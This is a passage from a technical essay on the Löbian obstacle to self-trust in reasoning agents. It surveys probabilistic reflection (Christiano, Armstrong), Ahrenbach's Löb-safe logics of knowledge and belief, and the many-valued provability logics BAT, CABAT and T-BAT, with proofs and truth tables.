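We can also check directly that there is no λ for this notion. Suppose PA proved λ ↔ ¬(λ ∧ Prov(⌜λ⌝)). If λ were false, the right-hand side would be true, and so λ would be true. This argument works inside PA, so PA would prove λ and then, by the equivalence, ¬Prov(⌜λ⌝). But whenever PA proves λ, it also proves Prov(⌜λ⌝), so PA would be inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, no such sentence exists.

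This is a good notion, but it doesn't help M. M learns Prov(⌜A⌝) from the assistant's report, and to get □A, M has to add the other half, A itself. The step from Prov(⌜A⌝) to □A is equivalent to the ordinary reflection instance Prov(⌜A⌝) → A. Epistemic Arithmetic leaves M with much the same gap, between formal proofs and the notion that obeys reflection, though the new definition makes it obvious what is missing.

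### A margin of error

All these definitions treat provability as a yes-or-no matter. An agent could instead assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. Write P(φ) for the probability it assigns to φ, and P(⌜φ⌝) for the expression in its own language that refers to this number. Paul Christiano proposed a reflection principle for such agents, which *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents as follows. For all numbers a and b,

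if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

The agent is therefore certain of any true statement that its probability for φ lies strictly between two given bounds, but it doesn't have to know the exact value. Sentences like λ make this leeway necessary. One such sentence is true if and only if the agent gives it a probability below 30%. If the agent knew its exact probability for the sentence, it would know whether the sentence was true, and that probability would be wrong. On Christiano's proposal, the agent assigns the sentence 30% and is certain that this probability lies between, say, 29.99% and 30.01%. It assigns a 30% chance that the probability is very slightly below 30%, and a 70% chance that it is not below 30%.

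Stuart Armstrong asked whether Löb's theorem still holds in this setting. Let □ₐφ mean that P(⌜φ⌝) is at least 1 − a, so a is the amount of doubt the agent allows. Armstrong considers versions of the three conditions in which a derivation may slightly reduce the agent's certainty. The letters stand for positive numbers that can be arbitrarily small.

- Necessitation: if the system proves φ, it proves □ₐφ.
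- Distribution: □ₐ(φ → ψ) → (□ᵦφ → □ₐ₊ᵦψ). The doubts about the two premises add up.
- Introspection: □ₐφ → □ₑ□ₐ₊ᵤφ. The agent is nearly certain of its own probability, but only with an additional margin u.

Suppose the system proves □ₐφ → φ for some fixed a. Choose a smaller number b, and let ψ be a sentence equivalent to □ᵦψ → φ. Löb's proof goes as follows, where c, d, e and u are other small numbers.

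1. □꜀(ψ → (□ᵦψ → φ)) (necessitation)
2. □_d ψ → □_{c+d}(□ᵦψ → φ) (from 1, by distribution)
3. □_d ψ → (□ₑ□ᵦψ → □_{c+d+e} φ) (from 2, by distribution)
4. □_d ψ → □ₑ□_{d+u} ψ (introspection)
5. □_d ψ → □_{c+d+e} φ (from 3 and 4, if d + u = b)
6. □_d ψ → φ (from 5 and the supposition, if c + d + e = a)

The next step in the original proof is to conclude ψ, which is equivalent to □ᵦψ → φ. That step fails here because line 6 has d in place of b, and d is smaller than b by the margin u. Suppose b is 5% and u is 1%. Line 6 then means that φ holds if ψ has a probability of at least 96%. To prove ψ, the system would need to derive φ from the weaker assumption that ψ has a probability of at least 95%.

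If u could be zero, d would equal b, and the system would prove ψ, then □ᵦψ by necessitation, and then φ. Shrinking u doesn't allow this, because every positive u leaves a gap between d and b. The system can prove a separate statement for each margin, but it can't combine them into one statement about all margins. Such a statement would let it reason about exact probabilities.

Armstrong also gives a counterexample to the theorem itself, so a different proof wouldn't work either. The counterexample is a system that also proves that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. The system proves ¬⊥, so it proves that the probability of ¬⊥ is as close to 1 as one likes, and that of ⊥ as close to 0. For any a below 1, it therefore refutes □ₐ⊥, and so it proves □ₐ⊥ → ⊥. If it is consistent, it doesn't prove ⊥. Hence a consistent system that proves this about probabilities can't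 have introspection without the extra margin.

The same argument works for any φ that the system refutes, so the result is much the same as with Rosser's predicate. Montague's theorem still applies. Fix any a above 0, and let λ be equivalent to ¬□ₐλ. If the system proved □ₐλ → λ, it would prove λ, and necessitation would give □ₐλ, which contradicts λ. A small margin of doubt blocks Löb's proof, but it doesn't let the agent accept □ₐφ → φ for every φ.

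Christiano's principle is more useful to M than these implications, though, because M may not need to be certain of A before it acts. Suppose M is certain of A ∨ □ₐA, the kind of disjunction that defeated the proposal to let M act on either A or □A. If P(A) were below 1 − a, the principle would make M certain that it was, and therefore certain that □ₐA is false. M would then have to be certain of A, which contradicts P(A) being below 1 − a. So P(A) is at least 1 − a, and M is nearly certain of A without having proved any instance of the reflection schema.

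The main difficulty is finding probabilities that satisfy the principle. Christiano's argument uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable P exists, but it doesn't give a way to compute P. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* calls for a computable version, and for a worked example of an agent using it to modify itself, before anyone treats the Löbian obstacle as solved.

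## Dropping introspection: "Löb-safe" logics of knowledge and belief

Armstrong's margin of doubt weakens introspection just enough to block Löb's proof, while Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* drops introspection altogether. It replaces □ with two operators, Kφ for "the agent knows φ" and Bφ for "the agent believes φ". For K, the reflection schema is Kφ → φ. Epistemic logicians call this the truth axiom, and hardly anyone disputes it.

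Ahrenbach starts from Raymond Smullyan's parallel between systems that prove sentences and reasoners who believe them. A sentence λ equivalent to ¬Bλ then means "the agent does not believe this sentence". People can understand and reason about such sentences, so Ahrenbach thinks a logic for human-like agents must allow them.

### Logics that crash

Ahrenbach defines a logic as crashing if Löb's axiom, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, is derivable for one of its operators and that operator's accessibility relation is serial or reflexive. A relation is serial if every world has at least one world accessible from it. For belief, this corresponds to the axiom Bφ → ¬B¬φ, called belief consistency. A reflexive relation, in which every world is accessible from itself, is also serial.

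A logic that crashes is inconsistent, for the same reason that GL can't prove □⊥ → ⊥. Belief consistency gives ¬B⊥, which is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥. Necessitation then gives B(B⊥ → ⊥), and from this Löb's axiom gives B⊥, which contradicts ¬B⊥.

The standard logics all have distribution and necessitation. If one of them also has introspection and allows self-referential sentences, Löb's axiom is derivable in it. Ahrenbach finds introspection in four well-known systems.

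| System | Axioms besides distribution | Where introspection comes from |
|---|---|---|
| S5, for knowledge | Kφ → φ; ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | derivable from these axioms |
| S4, Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge | Kφ → φ; Kφ → KKφ | an axiom |
| KD45, for belief | Bφ → ¬B¬φ; Bφ → BBφ; ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | an axiom |
| Kraus and Lehmann's system, for both | the S5 axioms for K; Bφ → ¬B¬φ; Kφ → Bφ; Bφ → KBφ | for K, as in S5; for B, because Bφ implies KBφ, which implies BBφ |

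In S5, the derivation uses negative introspection, ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ. The truth axiom gives φ → ¬K¬φ, and negative introspection extends this to φ → K¬K¬φ. Substituting Kφ for φ gives Kφ → K¬K¬Kφ. By negative introspection, ¬K¬Kφ also implies Kφ, so K¬K¬Kφ implies KKφ.

In both S5 and S4, K(Kφ → φ) follows from the truth axiom by necessitation, so adding Löb's axiom makes the agent know every sentence. The belief logics don't contain Bφ → φ, but they prove B(Bφ → φ). If the agent believes φ, it also believes Bφ → φ, because φ implies it. If the agent doesn't believe φ, negative introspection makes it believe ¬Bφ, which also implies Bφ → φ. So the agent believes every instance of the reflection schema for its own beliefs, and Thomason's theorem applies to it.

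All four systems are consistent as they stand, because K and B are operators and nothing in the logic produces a self-referential sentence. A defender could rely on this alone, as Epistemic Arithmetic does. Ahrenbach replies that logicians often add self-reference to these systems through common knowledge, where Cφ is equivalent to "φ, and everybody knows Cφ".

This example is weaker than it looks, because allowing common knowledge doesn't commit anyone to allowing λ. Cφ doesn't appear under a negation on the right-hand side, so every possible-worlds model has a solution to the equivalence. One can find one by counting Cφ as true everywhere, removing the worlds where the right-hand side fails, and repeating until nothing changes. With λ ↔ ¬Kλ, the negation can bring removed worlds back, so the process may never settle. Ahrenbach's more basic point, that people do understand sentences like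 λ, still stands.

### Reasonable and Supported Belief

One way to avoid the inconsistency is to keep Löb's theorem for knowledge and give up the truth axiom. Ahrenbach notes that agents with Löb's theorem can be useful. For example, programs that read each other's source code can use the theorem to prove that they will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating. But he isn't prepared to defend the idea that an agent can know something false, so he looks for logics in which no operator has both introspection and a serial relation.

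Both of his logics have distribution for K and B, the truth axiom, belief consistency, Kφ → Bφ, and necessitation for K. Necessitation for B follows, because whatever the agent knows it also believes. Neither logic has positive or negative introspection for either operator. Each adds one further condition on belief:

- Reasonable Belief: Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ. If the agent believes φ, it doesn't believe that it fails to know φ.
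- Supported Belief: Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ. If the agent believes φ, it doesn't know that it fails to know φ.

Ahrenbach contrasts these with Overconfident Belief, Bφ → BKφ, under which an agent that believes φ also believes that it knows φ. Since knowledge implies belief, BKφ implies BBφ, so this axiom would bring introspection back. Ahrenbach's earlier *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (2018) uses the axiom in a logic for analysing what airline pilots know and believe.

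Even the milder conditions are fairly strict. Before a lottery draw, someone who believes that their ticket will lose usually also believes that they don't know this. Reasonable Belief rules out that combination, so it fits only a demanding sense of belief. Ahrenbach does intend his agents to have strong evidence for what they believe.

He presents Supported Belief as the weaker condition. For a single sentence φ it is, since whatever the agent knows it believes. But as a schema covering every sentence, it implies Reasonable Belief:

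1. Suppose Bφ and B¬Kφ. Then B(φ ∧ ¬Kφ), by distribution.
2. Supported Belief, applied to φ ∧ ¬Kφ, gives ¬K¬K(φ ∧ ¬Kφ).
3. Nobody can know φ ∧ ¬Kφ, because knowing it would require both knowing φ and, by the truth axiom, not knowing φ. So ¬K(φ ∧ ¬Kφ) is a theorem.
4. Necessitation gives K¬K(φ ∧ ¬Kφ), which contradicts line 2.

The two logics therefore have exactly the same theorems, and any problem for one is a problem for the other.

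### The countermodels

To show that his logics are safe, Ahrenbach gives countermodels to introspection and to Löb's axiom. In the models below, the worlds accessible from a given world for K are those accessible from it for B, plus the world itself.

Four worlds are enough for a model in which Bφ → BBφ fails. In w, the agent's beliefs leave open v and t. In v they leave open only u, in t only t, and in u only u. Let φ be true everywhere except in u. In w the agent believes φ, since φ is true in both v and t. But in v it doesn't believe φ, so in w it doesn't believe that it believes φ. The model includes t to satisfy Reasonable Belief, because the agent knows φ in t and so in w doesn't believe that it fails to know φ. The same model shows that introspection fails for K.

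Ahrenbach's countermodel to Löb's axiom has two worlds, w and v. Only v is accessible from either world, and φ is false in v. In v, the agent doesn't believe φ, so Bφ → φ is true there. In w, the agent therefore believes Bφ → φ without believing φ.

The model can't separate safe logics from unsafe ones. Its belief relation also satisfies every axiom of KD45, which is unsafe, and without self-reference KD45 doesn't prove Löb's axiom either. We can't add self-reference to the model, because in v, Bφ has the same truth value as φ for every φ, so a sentence λ equivalent to ¬Bλ would be equivalent to its own negation.

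### Testing knowledge with λ

Ahrenbach's definition of "Löb-safe" requires only that each operator lack a serial relation or one of the conditions for Löb's theorem. But Montague's theorem, which the paper doesn't discuss, yields a contradiction without introspection. If a sentence λ is equivalent to ¬Kλ, the truth axiom yields ¬Kλ and therefore λ, and necessitation then yields Kλ. Both logics are Löb-safe, but they become inconsistent once they include such a sentence.

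Perlis proved in 1988 that the truth axiom and necessitation are enough to produce a contradiction in any theory that can describe substitutions in its own sentences. He stressed that these two principles are only a very weak part of S5.

The argument also has a possible-worlds version. Suppose λ ↔ ¬Kλ is true at every world of a reflexive model. If λ were false at some world, Kλ would be true there, so λ would be true at every accessible world, including that one, which is a contradiction. So λ is true at every world. But then Kλ is too, which makes λ false. So no reflexive model makes the equivalence true at every world. The lecture slides *Possible Worlds* state this as a general result about modal predicates and attribute it to Montague.

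Halbach and Rossi show that dropping necessitation for K and keeping it only for belief doesn't avoid the contradiction if knowledge is justified true belief. The truth axiom holds by definition on this account, and λ and ¬Kλ follow as before. Someone who has proved λ believes it with justification. Since λ is also true, they know it, which contradicts ¬Kλ.

### Testing belief with λ

For belief, the agent accepts the schema about itself if B(Bφ → φ) holds for every φ. Ahrenbach's logics don't prove this, as a model with three worlds shows. In w the agent considers v and u possible, and in v and u it considers only u possible. Let φ be true in u and false in v. Then in v the agent believes φ falsely. Since the agent considers v possible in w, it doesn't rule out having a false belief there, and B(Bφ → φ) is false in w.

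Adding B(Bφ → φ) as an axiom would cause a contradiction. Let λ now be equivalent to ¬Bλ. The version of Thomason's proof that uses necessitation instead of introspection then shows that the agent believes both Bλ and ¬Bλ, which belief consistency forbids.

Perlis suggests why beliefs of this kind are risky. If an agent has exactly two beliefs and comes to believe that it has exactly two, it now has three, and the new belief is false. The schema also describes the agent's beliefs as a whole, so accepting it can change those beliefs.

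Leaving out B(Bφ → φ) is not enough, however, because Reasonable Belief causes a contradiction by itself:

1. λ ↔ ¬Bλ
2. Bλ → B¬Bλ (from 1, by necessitation and distribution)
3. B¬Bλ → B¬Kλ (because Kλ implies Bλ)
4. Bλ → ¬B¬Kλ (Reasonable Belief)
5. ¬Bλ (from 2, 3 and 4)
6. λ (from 1 and 5)
7. Bλ (from 6, by necessitation)

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other. The derivation doesn't use the truth axiom, so dropping that axiom wouldn't make the logic with Reasonable Belief consistent. The contradiction arises because Reasonable Belief retains a little introspection. It implies Bφ → ¬B¬Bφ, so an agent that believes φ doesn't also believe that it doesn't believe φ. An agent that believed λ would break this rule, because it would infer ¬Bλ from λ.

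If we also remove Reasonable Belief, belief still has necessitation, distribution and belief consistency. These are consistent even with self-reference, since Feferman's predicate satisfies all three. But they are harder to reconcile with possible worlds, as *Possible Worlds* shows for languages in which □ is a predicate. A model with the full range of self-referential sentences exists for every assignment of truth values to the ordinary sentences exactly when every chain of accessible worlds ends. A serial relation always has an endless chain, so at least some assignments have no such model.

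The proof uses Löb's theorem even when □ lacks introspection. The language can define a second predicate, "true at every world reachable in one or more steps", which satisfies introspection automatically. Löb's axiom therefore holds for this predicate and rules out endless chains. This doesn't conflict with the consistency of Feferman's predicate, because the slides consider only worlds with the ordinary sentences and numbers, whereas a consistent theory may have only models with extra, nonstandard elements.

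### What a modest agent can do

Without self-reference, both of Ahrenbach's logics are consistent, because all their axioms are true if Kφ and Bφ both mean φ. Their other models make them useful for describing an agent that knows only truths, may not know what it knows, and allows that some of its beliefs may be false. Such an agent is more realistic than the one in KD45, which is certain that it has no false beliefs.

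But if we give up self-reference, there is no logical need to drop introspection, as Epistemic Arithmetic shows. If we retain self-reference, dropping introspection isn't enough to keep the truth axiom, and Ahrenbach would also have to restrict necessitation, as Alexander does.

Machine M has KA → A, but it can't use this to infer A from the assistant's report of a formal proof because, as in Epistemic Arithmetic, the report doesn't give it KA. Even if M learns from the report that it is committed to believing A, it still can't infer A, because the logic omits B(BA → A) by design.

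## Many-valued logics of informal provability: BAT, CABAT and T-BAT

Ahrenbach keeps classical logic and changes what an agent knows about its own beliefs, whereas Pawel Pawlowski and Rafal Urbaniak change how sentences get their values. They want a logic of informal provability, so reflection has to hold in it, and they ultimately want □ to be a predicate. They object to the limits of Epistemic Arithmetic's operator and to systems that drop one of the standard conditions on provability. They treat provability as partial, so some sentences are provable, some are refutable, and the rest are neither. This approach has produced three logics, BAT, CABAT and T-BAT. Only T-BAT contains the whole reflection schema, but like the systems they object to, it drops one of the standard conditions.

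### Kripke's partial truth predicate

This approach is modelled on Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which addresses a problem much like Montague's. If a predicate Tr satisfies "Tr(⌜φ⌝) if and only if φ" for every φ, the sentence "this sentence is not true" leads to a contradiction. Kripke avoided this by leaving Tr undefined for some sentences.

Kripke builds the truth predicate Tr in stages. At the start, no sentence counts as true or false. At each later stage, sentences that came out true at an earlier stage join the extension of Tr (what it applies to), and those that came out false join its antiextension (what it definitely doesn't apply to). Eventually a stage adds nothing new. At this fixed point, every sentence φ has the same status as Tr(⌜φ⌝), and "this sentence is not true" is in neither set.

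Kripke also needs rules for compound sentences with undefined parts. The usual choice is strong Kleene logic, in which a disjunction is true if at least one part is true, false if both parts are false, and undefined otherwise. Pawlowski and Urbaniak argue these rules don't suit provability. Suppose neither p nor ¬p is provable. Strong Kleene logic then leaves p ∨ ¬p undefined, but any mathematician can prove it.

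The same thing happens with disjunctions that aren't logical truths. Let Con₂ be the statement that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. PA can neither prove nor refute Con(PA) or Con₂. Yet PA proves ¬Con₂ ∨ Con(PA), because the consistency of a stronger system implies that of a weaker one. It doesn't prove Con₂ ∨ Con(PA), because that disjunction implies Con(PA). All the disjuncts have the same status, but only the first disjunction is provable, so the status of a disjunction isn't determined by the status of its disjuncts.

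### Tables with more than one entry

A non-deterministic matrix, or Nmatrix, deals with this by letting a truth table offer a choice. It consists of

- a set of values;
- a non-empty subset of these, the designated values, which count as good enough to assert;
- for each connective, a table that assigns a non-empty set of permitted outputs to each combination of inputs.

A valuation gives every sentence one value, and a compound's value must be one the table permits. This choice is independent for each sentence, so p ∨ q and p ∨ r can get different values even if q and r have the same one. A tautology is a sentence that has a designated value in every valuation, and a conclusion follows from premises if it is designated in every valuation where all the premises are.

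Otakar Zich and Zygmunt Zawirski independently invented such tables in the 1930s. In the 1980s John Kearns used them to interpret standard modal logics without possible worlds, and Yuri Ivlev used them for modal logics that lack necessitation. Arnon Avron later introduced the term "Nmatrix" and the general theory.

BAT has three values: 1 (informally provable), 0 (informally refutable) and n (neither). Only 1 is designated. With the order 0, n, 1, a disjunction takes the higher of its parts' values and a conjunction the lower, except when both parts are n. Then the disjunction may be n or 1, and the conjunction may be n or 0. The implication φ → ψ works like ¬φ ∨ ψ. Negation and □ have these tables:

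| φ | ¬φ | □φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| n | n | n or 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A proof of φ also shows that φ is provable (□φ), and a refutation of φ also refutes □φ. If φ is undecidable, □φ is refutable when φ can be proved undecidable, and is undecidable otherwise.

### What the closure condition repairs

BAT is too permissive to serve as a logic of proof. One can give every letter the value n and then choose n at every step, so BAT has no tautologies. Disjunction isn't symmetric, because a valuation may give p ∨ q the value 1 and q ∨ p the value n. A valuation may also leave both p ∨ ¬p and ¬p ∨ p undecided and make their conjunction refutable, although that conjunction is provable in classical logic.

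CABAT removes these valuations by requiring that □ψ have the value 1 whenever ψ follows classically from φ₁, …, φₖ and each □φᵢ has the value 1. Since □φ has the value 1 exactly when φ does, provable sentences are closed under classical logic. Equivalently, CABAT keeps only the valuations that give every classical tautology the value 1 and give classically equivalent sentences the same value.

This repair makes the semantics more complicated. BAT's tables let us build a valuation from the bottom up, but for CABAT we have to build BAT valuations first and then check each against all of classical logic. Pawlowski (2021), in *Non-deterministic Logic of Informal Provability has no Finite Characterization*, proves that neither logic has an ordinary truth-table semantics with finitely many values, and that possible-worlds models don't fit either logic. One obstacle for CABAT is that the usual possible-worlds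 models make equivalent sentences interchangeable inside a box. In CABAT, if p is undecidable, so is p ∧ p, but the table for □ still allows □p to be n while □(p ∧ p) is 0.

CABAT also doesn't contain the reflection schema □φ → φ. One may infer φ from □φ, because □φ has the value 1 only when φ does, but the implication can have the value n. Suppose there are two situations, and a sentence has the value 1 if it is true in both, 0 if it is false in both, and n otherwise. Let □φ be true in both situations if φ is, true only in the second if φ is true only in the first, and false in both otherwise. This satisfies BAT's tables and the closure condition. If p is true only in the first situation, then □p is true only in the second, so □p → p is true in the first and false in the second, and its value is n.

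The same example shows that p ∨ □p can be provable without p being provable. A disjunction of this kind blocked machine M. CABAT lets M use reflection only on a sentence □A that it has already established outright.

λ makes the problem unavoidable. Suppose that λ ↔ ¬□λ has the value 1. If λ were 1, ¬□λ would be 0, and if λ were 0, ¬□λ would be 1, so λ must be n. □λ must be n as well, because if it were 0, ¬□λ would be provable and then λ would be too. So λ is undecidable, and whether λ is provable is also undecidable. If □λ → λ had the value 1, λ would follow from it and the equivalence by classical logic, and the closure condition would make λ provable. The reflection instance for λ therefore has the value n. In a logic whose only designated value means "provable", that counts against it even if it is true.

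### Separating truth from provability

T-BAT splits the middle value in two. A sentence that mathematicians can neither prove nor refute is still either true or false, so there are four values:

- P: true and provable
- t: true, but neither provable nor refutable
- f: false, but neither provable nor refutable
- R: false and refutable

P and t are both designated, so a tautology of T-BAT is a sentence that is always true, whether or not it is provable. *T-BAT semantics and its logics* (Pawlowski 2023) gives the following tables.

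| φ | ¬φ | □φ |
|---|---|---|
| P | R | P |
| t | f | f or R |
| f | t | f or R |
| R | P | R |

For φ → ψ, the row gives the value of φ and the column the value of ψ:

| φ → ψ | ψ = P | ψ = t | ψ = f | ψ = R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = P | P | t | f | R |
| φ = t | P | P or t | f | f |
| φ = f | P | P or t | P or t | t |
| φ = R | P | P | P | P |

The entries with a single value follow from assuming that whatever is provable is true and that classical reasoning from provable premises gives provable conclusions. For example, if φ is provable and ψ is true but unprovable, the entry for φ → ψ is t. The implication is true because ψ is true, and it can't be provable, because ψ would then be provable by modus ponens.

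Provability in PA shows why some entries need a choice. Con₂ and Con(PA) are both true but unprovable in PA, and PA proves Con₂ → Con(PA). The converse, Con(PA) → Con₂, is also true, but PA can't prove it, because PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency. So t → t may be either P or t. Pawlowski's example of a t → t implication with value t is Prov(⌜Con(PA)⌝) → Con(PA), but PA doesn't prove Con(PA), so the antecedent is false and the example illustrates f → t instead. The entry for f → f also needs a choice. PA proves ¬Con(PA) → ¬Con(PA), but if φ is any false sentence that PA doesn't decide, Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ is true because PA doesn't prove φ, and unprovable by Löb's theorem.

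The entry for f → R corrects the original table for T-BAT, where Pawlowski and Urbaniak allowed both P and t, which Pawlowski considers a typo. The value can't be P, because if φ → ψ were provable and ψ refutable, φ would also be refutable and so couldn't have the value f. The corrected tables define a logic that Hitoshi Omori and Daniel Skurt had already studied as S4⁻. Pawlowski and Urbaniak had claimed that T-BAT was the same logic as S4⁻ and had taken their axioms from it, but those axioms did not match the semantics given by the printed table.

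### From tables to axioms

Pawlowski's new axiomatisation starts from a basic system called W, which has classical propositional logic, reflection and modus ponens. W is what remains if the tables record only whether the output is designated. Each value can be written as a formula: P as □φ, t as φ ∧ ¬□φ, f as ¬φ ∧ ¬□¬φ, and R as □¬φ. A table entry then becomes an implication from the formulas for the inputs to the formula for the output, and one adds these implications to W as axioms. Here are five of them, slightly simplified:

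| Table entry | Axiom |
|---|---|
| if φ is P, ¬φ is R | □φ → □¬¬φ |
| if φ is P, □φ is P | □φ → □□φ |
| if φ is R, □φ is R | □¬φ → □¬□φ |
| P → t is t | □φ ∧ ψ ∧ ¬□ψ → ¬□(φ → ψ) |
| f → R is t | ¬φ ∧ ¬□¬φ ∧ □¬ψ → ¬□(φ → ψ) |

The second axiom is introspection. The fourth is equivalent to distribution in W. If φ → ψ and φ are both provable, then by reflection both are true, so ψ is true, and the axiom rules out that ψ is unprovable. Pawlowski proves that the axioms for all the single-valued entries together give exactly the inferences that the tables validate.

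T-BAT thus has reflection, distribution and introspection, the modal axioms of S4, which is the logic of Epistemic Arithmetic's box. But its only rule is modus ponens. Every theorem of T-BAT is also a theorem of S4, because the facts about □ at any world of an S4 model fit the four-valued tables. So adding necessitation to T-BAT gives exactly S4.

The third axiom, □¬φ → □¬□φ, is also a theorem of S4, but PA's own provability predicate doesn't satisfy it. PA proves ¬⊥, so with ⊥ for φ the axiom would require PA to prove ¬□⊥, its own consistency. The principle is more plausible for informal provability, because a refutation of φ shows that φ is false and, since only truths are informally provable, that φ is not provable.

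### Reflection without Löb's theorem or necessitation

One can check reflection and Löb's axiom by going through the possible values of φ and □φ.

| φ | □φ | □φ → φ | □(□φ → φ) | □(□φ → φ) → □φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | P | P | P |
| t | f | P or t | P, f or R | P, t or f |
| t | R | P | P | R |
| f | f | P or t | P, f or R | P, t or f |
| f | R | P | P | R |
| R | R | P | P | R |

The third column contains only designated values, so □φ → φ is a tautology for every φ. Unlike in CABAT, M can therefore infer A from A ∨ □A.

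The last column shows that Löb's axiom can fail. Suppose φ is true but unprovable, and its unprovability is provable, as in the third row. Then □φ → φ is provable because □φ is refutable, but φ isn't provable, so Löb's axiom is false. When φ is refutable, the axiom fails in every valuation. The rule form of Löb's theorem also fails, since every instance of reflection is a theorem of T-BAT but not every sentence is.

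The fourth column shows that necessitation fails for the reflection schema itself. Although □φ → φ is always true, it may have the value t, and then □(□φ → φ) is false. A logic designed to accept λ has to allow this, but T-BAT also loses necessitation for the simplest logical truths. For example, p → p is a tautology, but if p has the value t, the table for → allows p → p to have the value t as well, and then □(p → p) is false.

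This is hard to accept in a logic of informal proof. The tables allow t → t to be unprovable because some implications between unprovable truths are unprovable, but p → p isn't one of them. T-BAT's tables depend only on the values of the two halves, so they treat p → p like an implication between two different sentences with the same value. CABAT's closure condition solved this problem, but T-BAT as Pawlowski defines it has no corresponding condition. He suggests that this kind of semantics could be useful for studying notions that distinguish between logically equivalent sentences. Belief may be such a notion, but provability by any argument mathematicians accept doesn't seem to be.

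### λ is true and unprovable

In T-BAT, the equivalence λ ↔ ¬□λ determines the value of λ. If λ were P, □λ would be P and ¬□λ would be R. If λ were f or R, □λ would be false, so ¬□λ would be true and λ false. Both cases contradict the equivalence, so λ must have the value t, which means it is true and unprovable.

The first five lines of Montague's proof are valid here, and their conclusion is that λ is true. The sixth line fails because it applies necessitation to λ.

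If the equivalence is provable, as the diagonal lemma ensures in arithmetic, □λ must have the value f. It can't be R, because ¬□λ would then be P, and P → t is t, so one direction of the equivalence would be unprovable. The choice in the table for □ is therefore essential. If □φ were R whenever φ is t, every unprovable truth would be provably unprovable, and no value of λ would make the equivalence provable.

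However, the tables do allow the equivalence and □λ → λ to be provable together while λ remains unprovable. By classical logic, λ follows from ¬□λ → λ and □λ → λ, since either □λ or ¬□λ holds. The tautology that expresses this inference is

(¬□λ → λ) → ((□λ → λ) → λ)

If both premises have the value P, then (□λ → λ) → λ has the value of P → t, which is t. The whole tautology is again P → t, so it also has the value t. T-BAT therefore describes an agent that can prove both premises but can't prove the tautology that connects them to the conclusion. A more reasonable agent can prove the tautology, and for that agent □λ → λ must be true and unprovable.

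### Adding quantifiers

For □ to be a predicate of sentences, the logic needs variables and quantifiers. Pawlowski and Urbaniak's first-order version of BAT follows Kripke closely. Each predicate has an extension, an antiextension and a fringe containing the objects for which it is undefined. Universal statements behave like infinite conjunctions and existential statements like infinite disjunctions. For example, "for all x, φ(x)" is 1 if every instance is 1, and 0 if any instance is 0. If every instance is n, the universal statement may be n or 0. If some instances are n and the rest are 1, the universal statement is n.

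First-order BAT has the weaknesses of the propositional version, so it needs strengthening too. An obvious idea is to keep only the valuations that leave as little as possible undecided, but Pawlowski and Urbaniak show that this removes every valuation of any model with an undecided atomic sentence. Let p be such a sentence, and consider

- p → (p ∧ p), which can be 1 only if p ∧ p is n;
- ¬(p ∧ p), which can be 1 only if p ∧ p is 0.

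Some valuation gives the first sentence the value 1, and another gives the second sentence 1. The filter therefore requires both sentences to have the value 1, which is impossible in any single valuation. A variant of the filter fails for similar reasons. Pawlowski and Urbaniak fall back on the conditions that define CABAT: tautologies get 1, and equivalent sentences get the same value. In the resulting first-order CABAT, the same sentences follow from any finite set of premises as in classical logic. They concede that its models are not easy to access and that it is unpleasant to work with.

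In *Nondeterministic first-order T-BAT logic*, Pawlowski and colleagues extend T-BAT to a first-order language. T-BAT was the only one of the three logics that still lacked quantifiers.

Pawlowski and Urbaniak sketch a construction for arithmetic. It starts with a theory T that includes Robinson arithmetic and is true of the natural numbers, and adds a predicate □ to its language. Every theorem of T gets the value 1, and its code goes into the extension of □. The codes of refutable sentences go into the antiextension. Kripke's stages then enlarge both sets until they reach a fixed point. Pawlowski and Urbaniak list problems with this construction, including that it works badly for sentences the model leaves undecided and that BAT is too weak to give an interesting theory.

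Their models also conflict with their motivating example, which relied on Con(PA) being undecided. The only basic predicate of arithmetic is identity, and the models give it an empty fringe, so no atomic sentence is undecided. By one of their theorems, no sentence is then undecided at all. Over the natural numbers, every sentence without □ is therefore 1 or 0, and Con(PA) gets 1 because no number codes a proof of 0=1. In such a model, 1 comes close to meaning "true", and reading it as "informally provable" would imply that every arithmetical truth is informally provable. Some philosophers believe this, but it is a large assumption to build into a logic of proof.

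### Is there a consistent arithmetic with such a predicate?

Neither the paper on first-order BAT nor *T-BAT semantics and its logics* proves that an arithmetic of the intended kind is consistent. But a short argument settles the question of consistency for the principles of propositional T-BAT, with □ as a predicate.

We add a new predicate □ to the language of PA and allow it in the induction axioms. Let Σ be the smallest set of sentences that contains the resulting axioms and is closed under classical logic and two further rules: from φ infer □φ, and from ¬φ infer ¬□φ. We read □φ as "φ is in Σ".

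1. Σ is consistent. Start with any interpretation of □ over the natural numbers. At each later stage, let □ apply to exactly the sentences that were true at the stage before. If a derivation uses the two further rules at most k times, its conclusion is true at every stage from the kth onwards. A contradiction is never true, so Σ contains none.
2. Everything in Σ is true when □ means "in Σ". The axioms are true of the natural numbers, and classical logic preserves truth. If φ is in Σ, □φ is true by definition. If ¬φ is in Σ, φ isn't, because Σ is consistent, so ¬□φ is true.
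3. Hence □φ → φ is true for every φ. If we give the value P to the sentences in Σ, R to those whose negations are in Σ, and t or f to the rest, all of T-BAT's tables are correct. So every theorem of T-BAT is true, whichever sentences we put for its letters.

The arithmetic that consists of PA and all these instances of T-BAT's theorems is therefore consistent. It proves a sentence λ, although λ is not in Σ. It can also have □A as an axiom for every theorem A of PA, including p → p for every sentence p, so T-BAT gives up more of necessitation than it needs to. But the arithmetic can't apply necessitation to everything it proves with the help of reflection.

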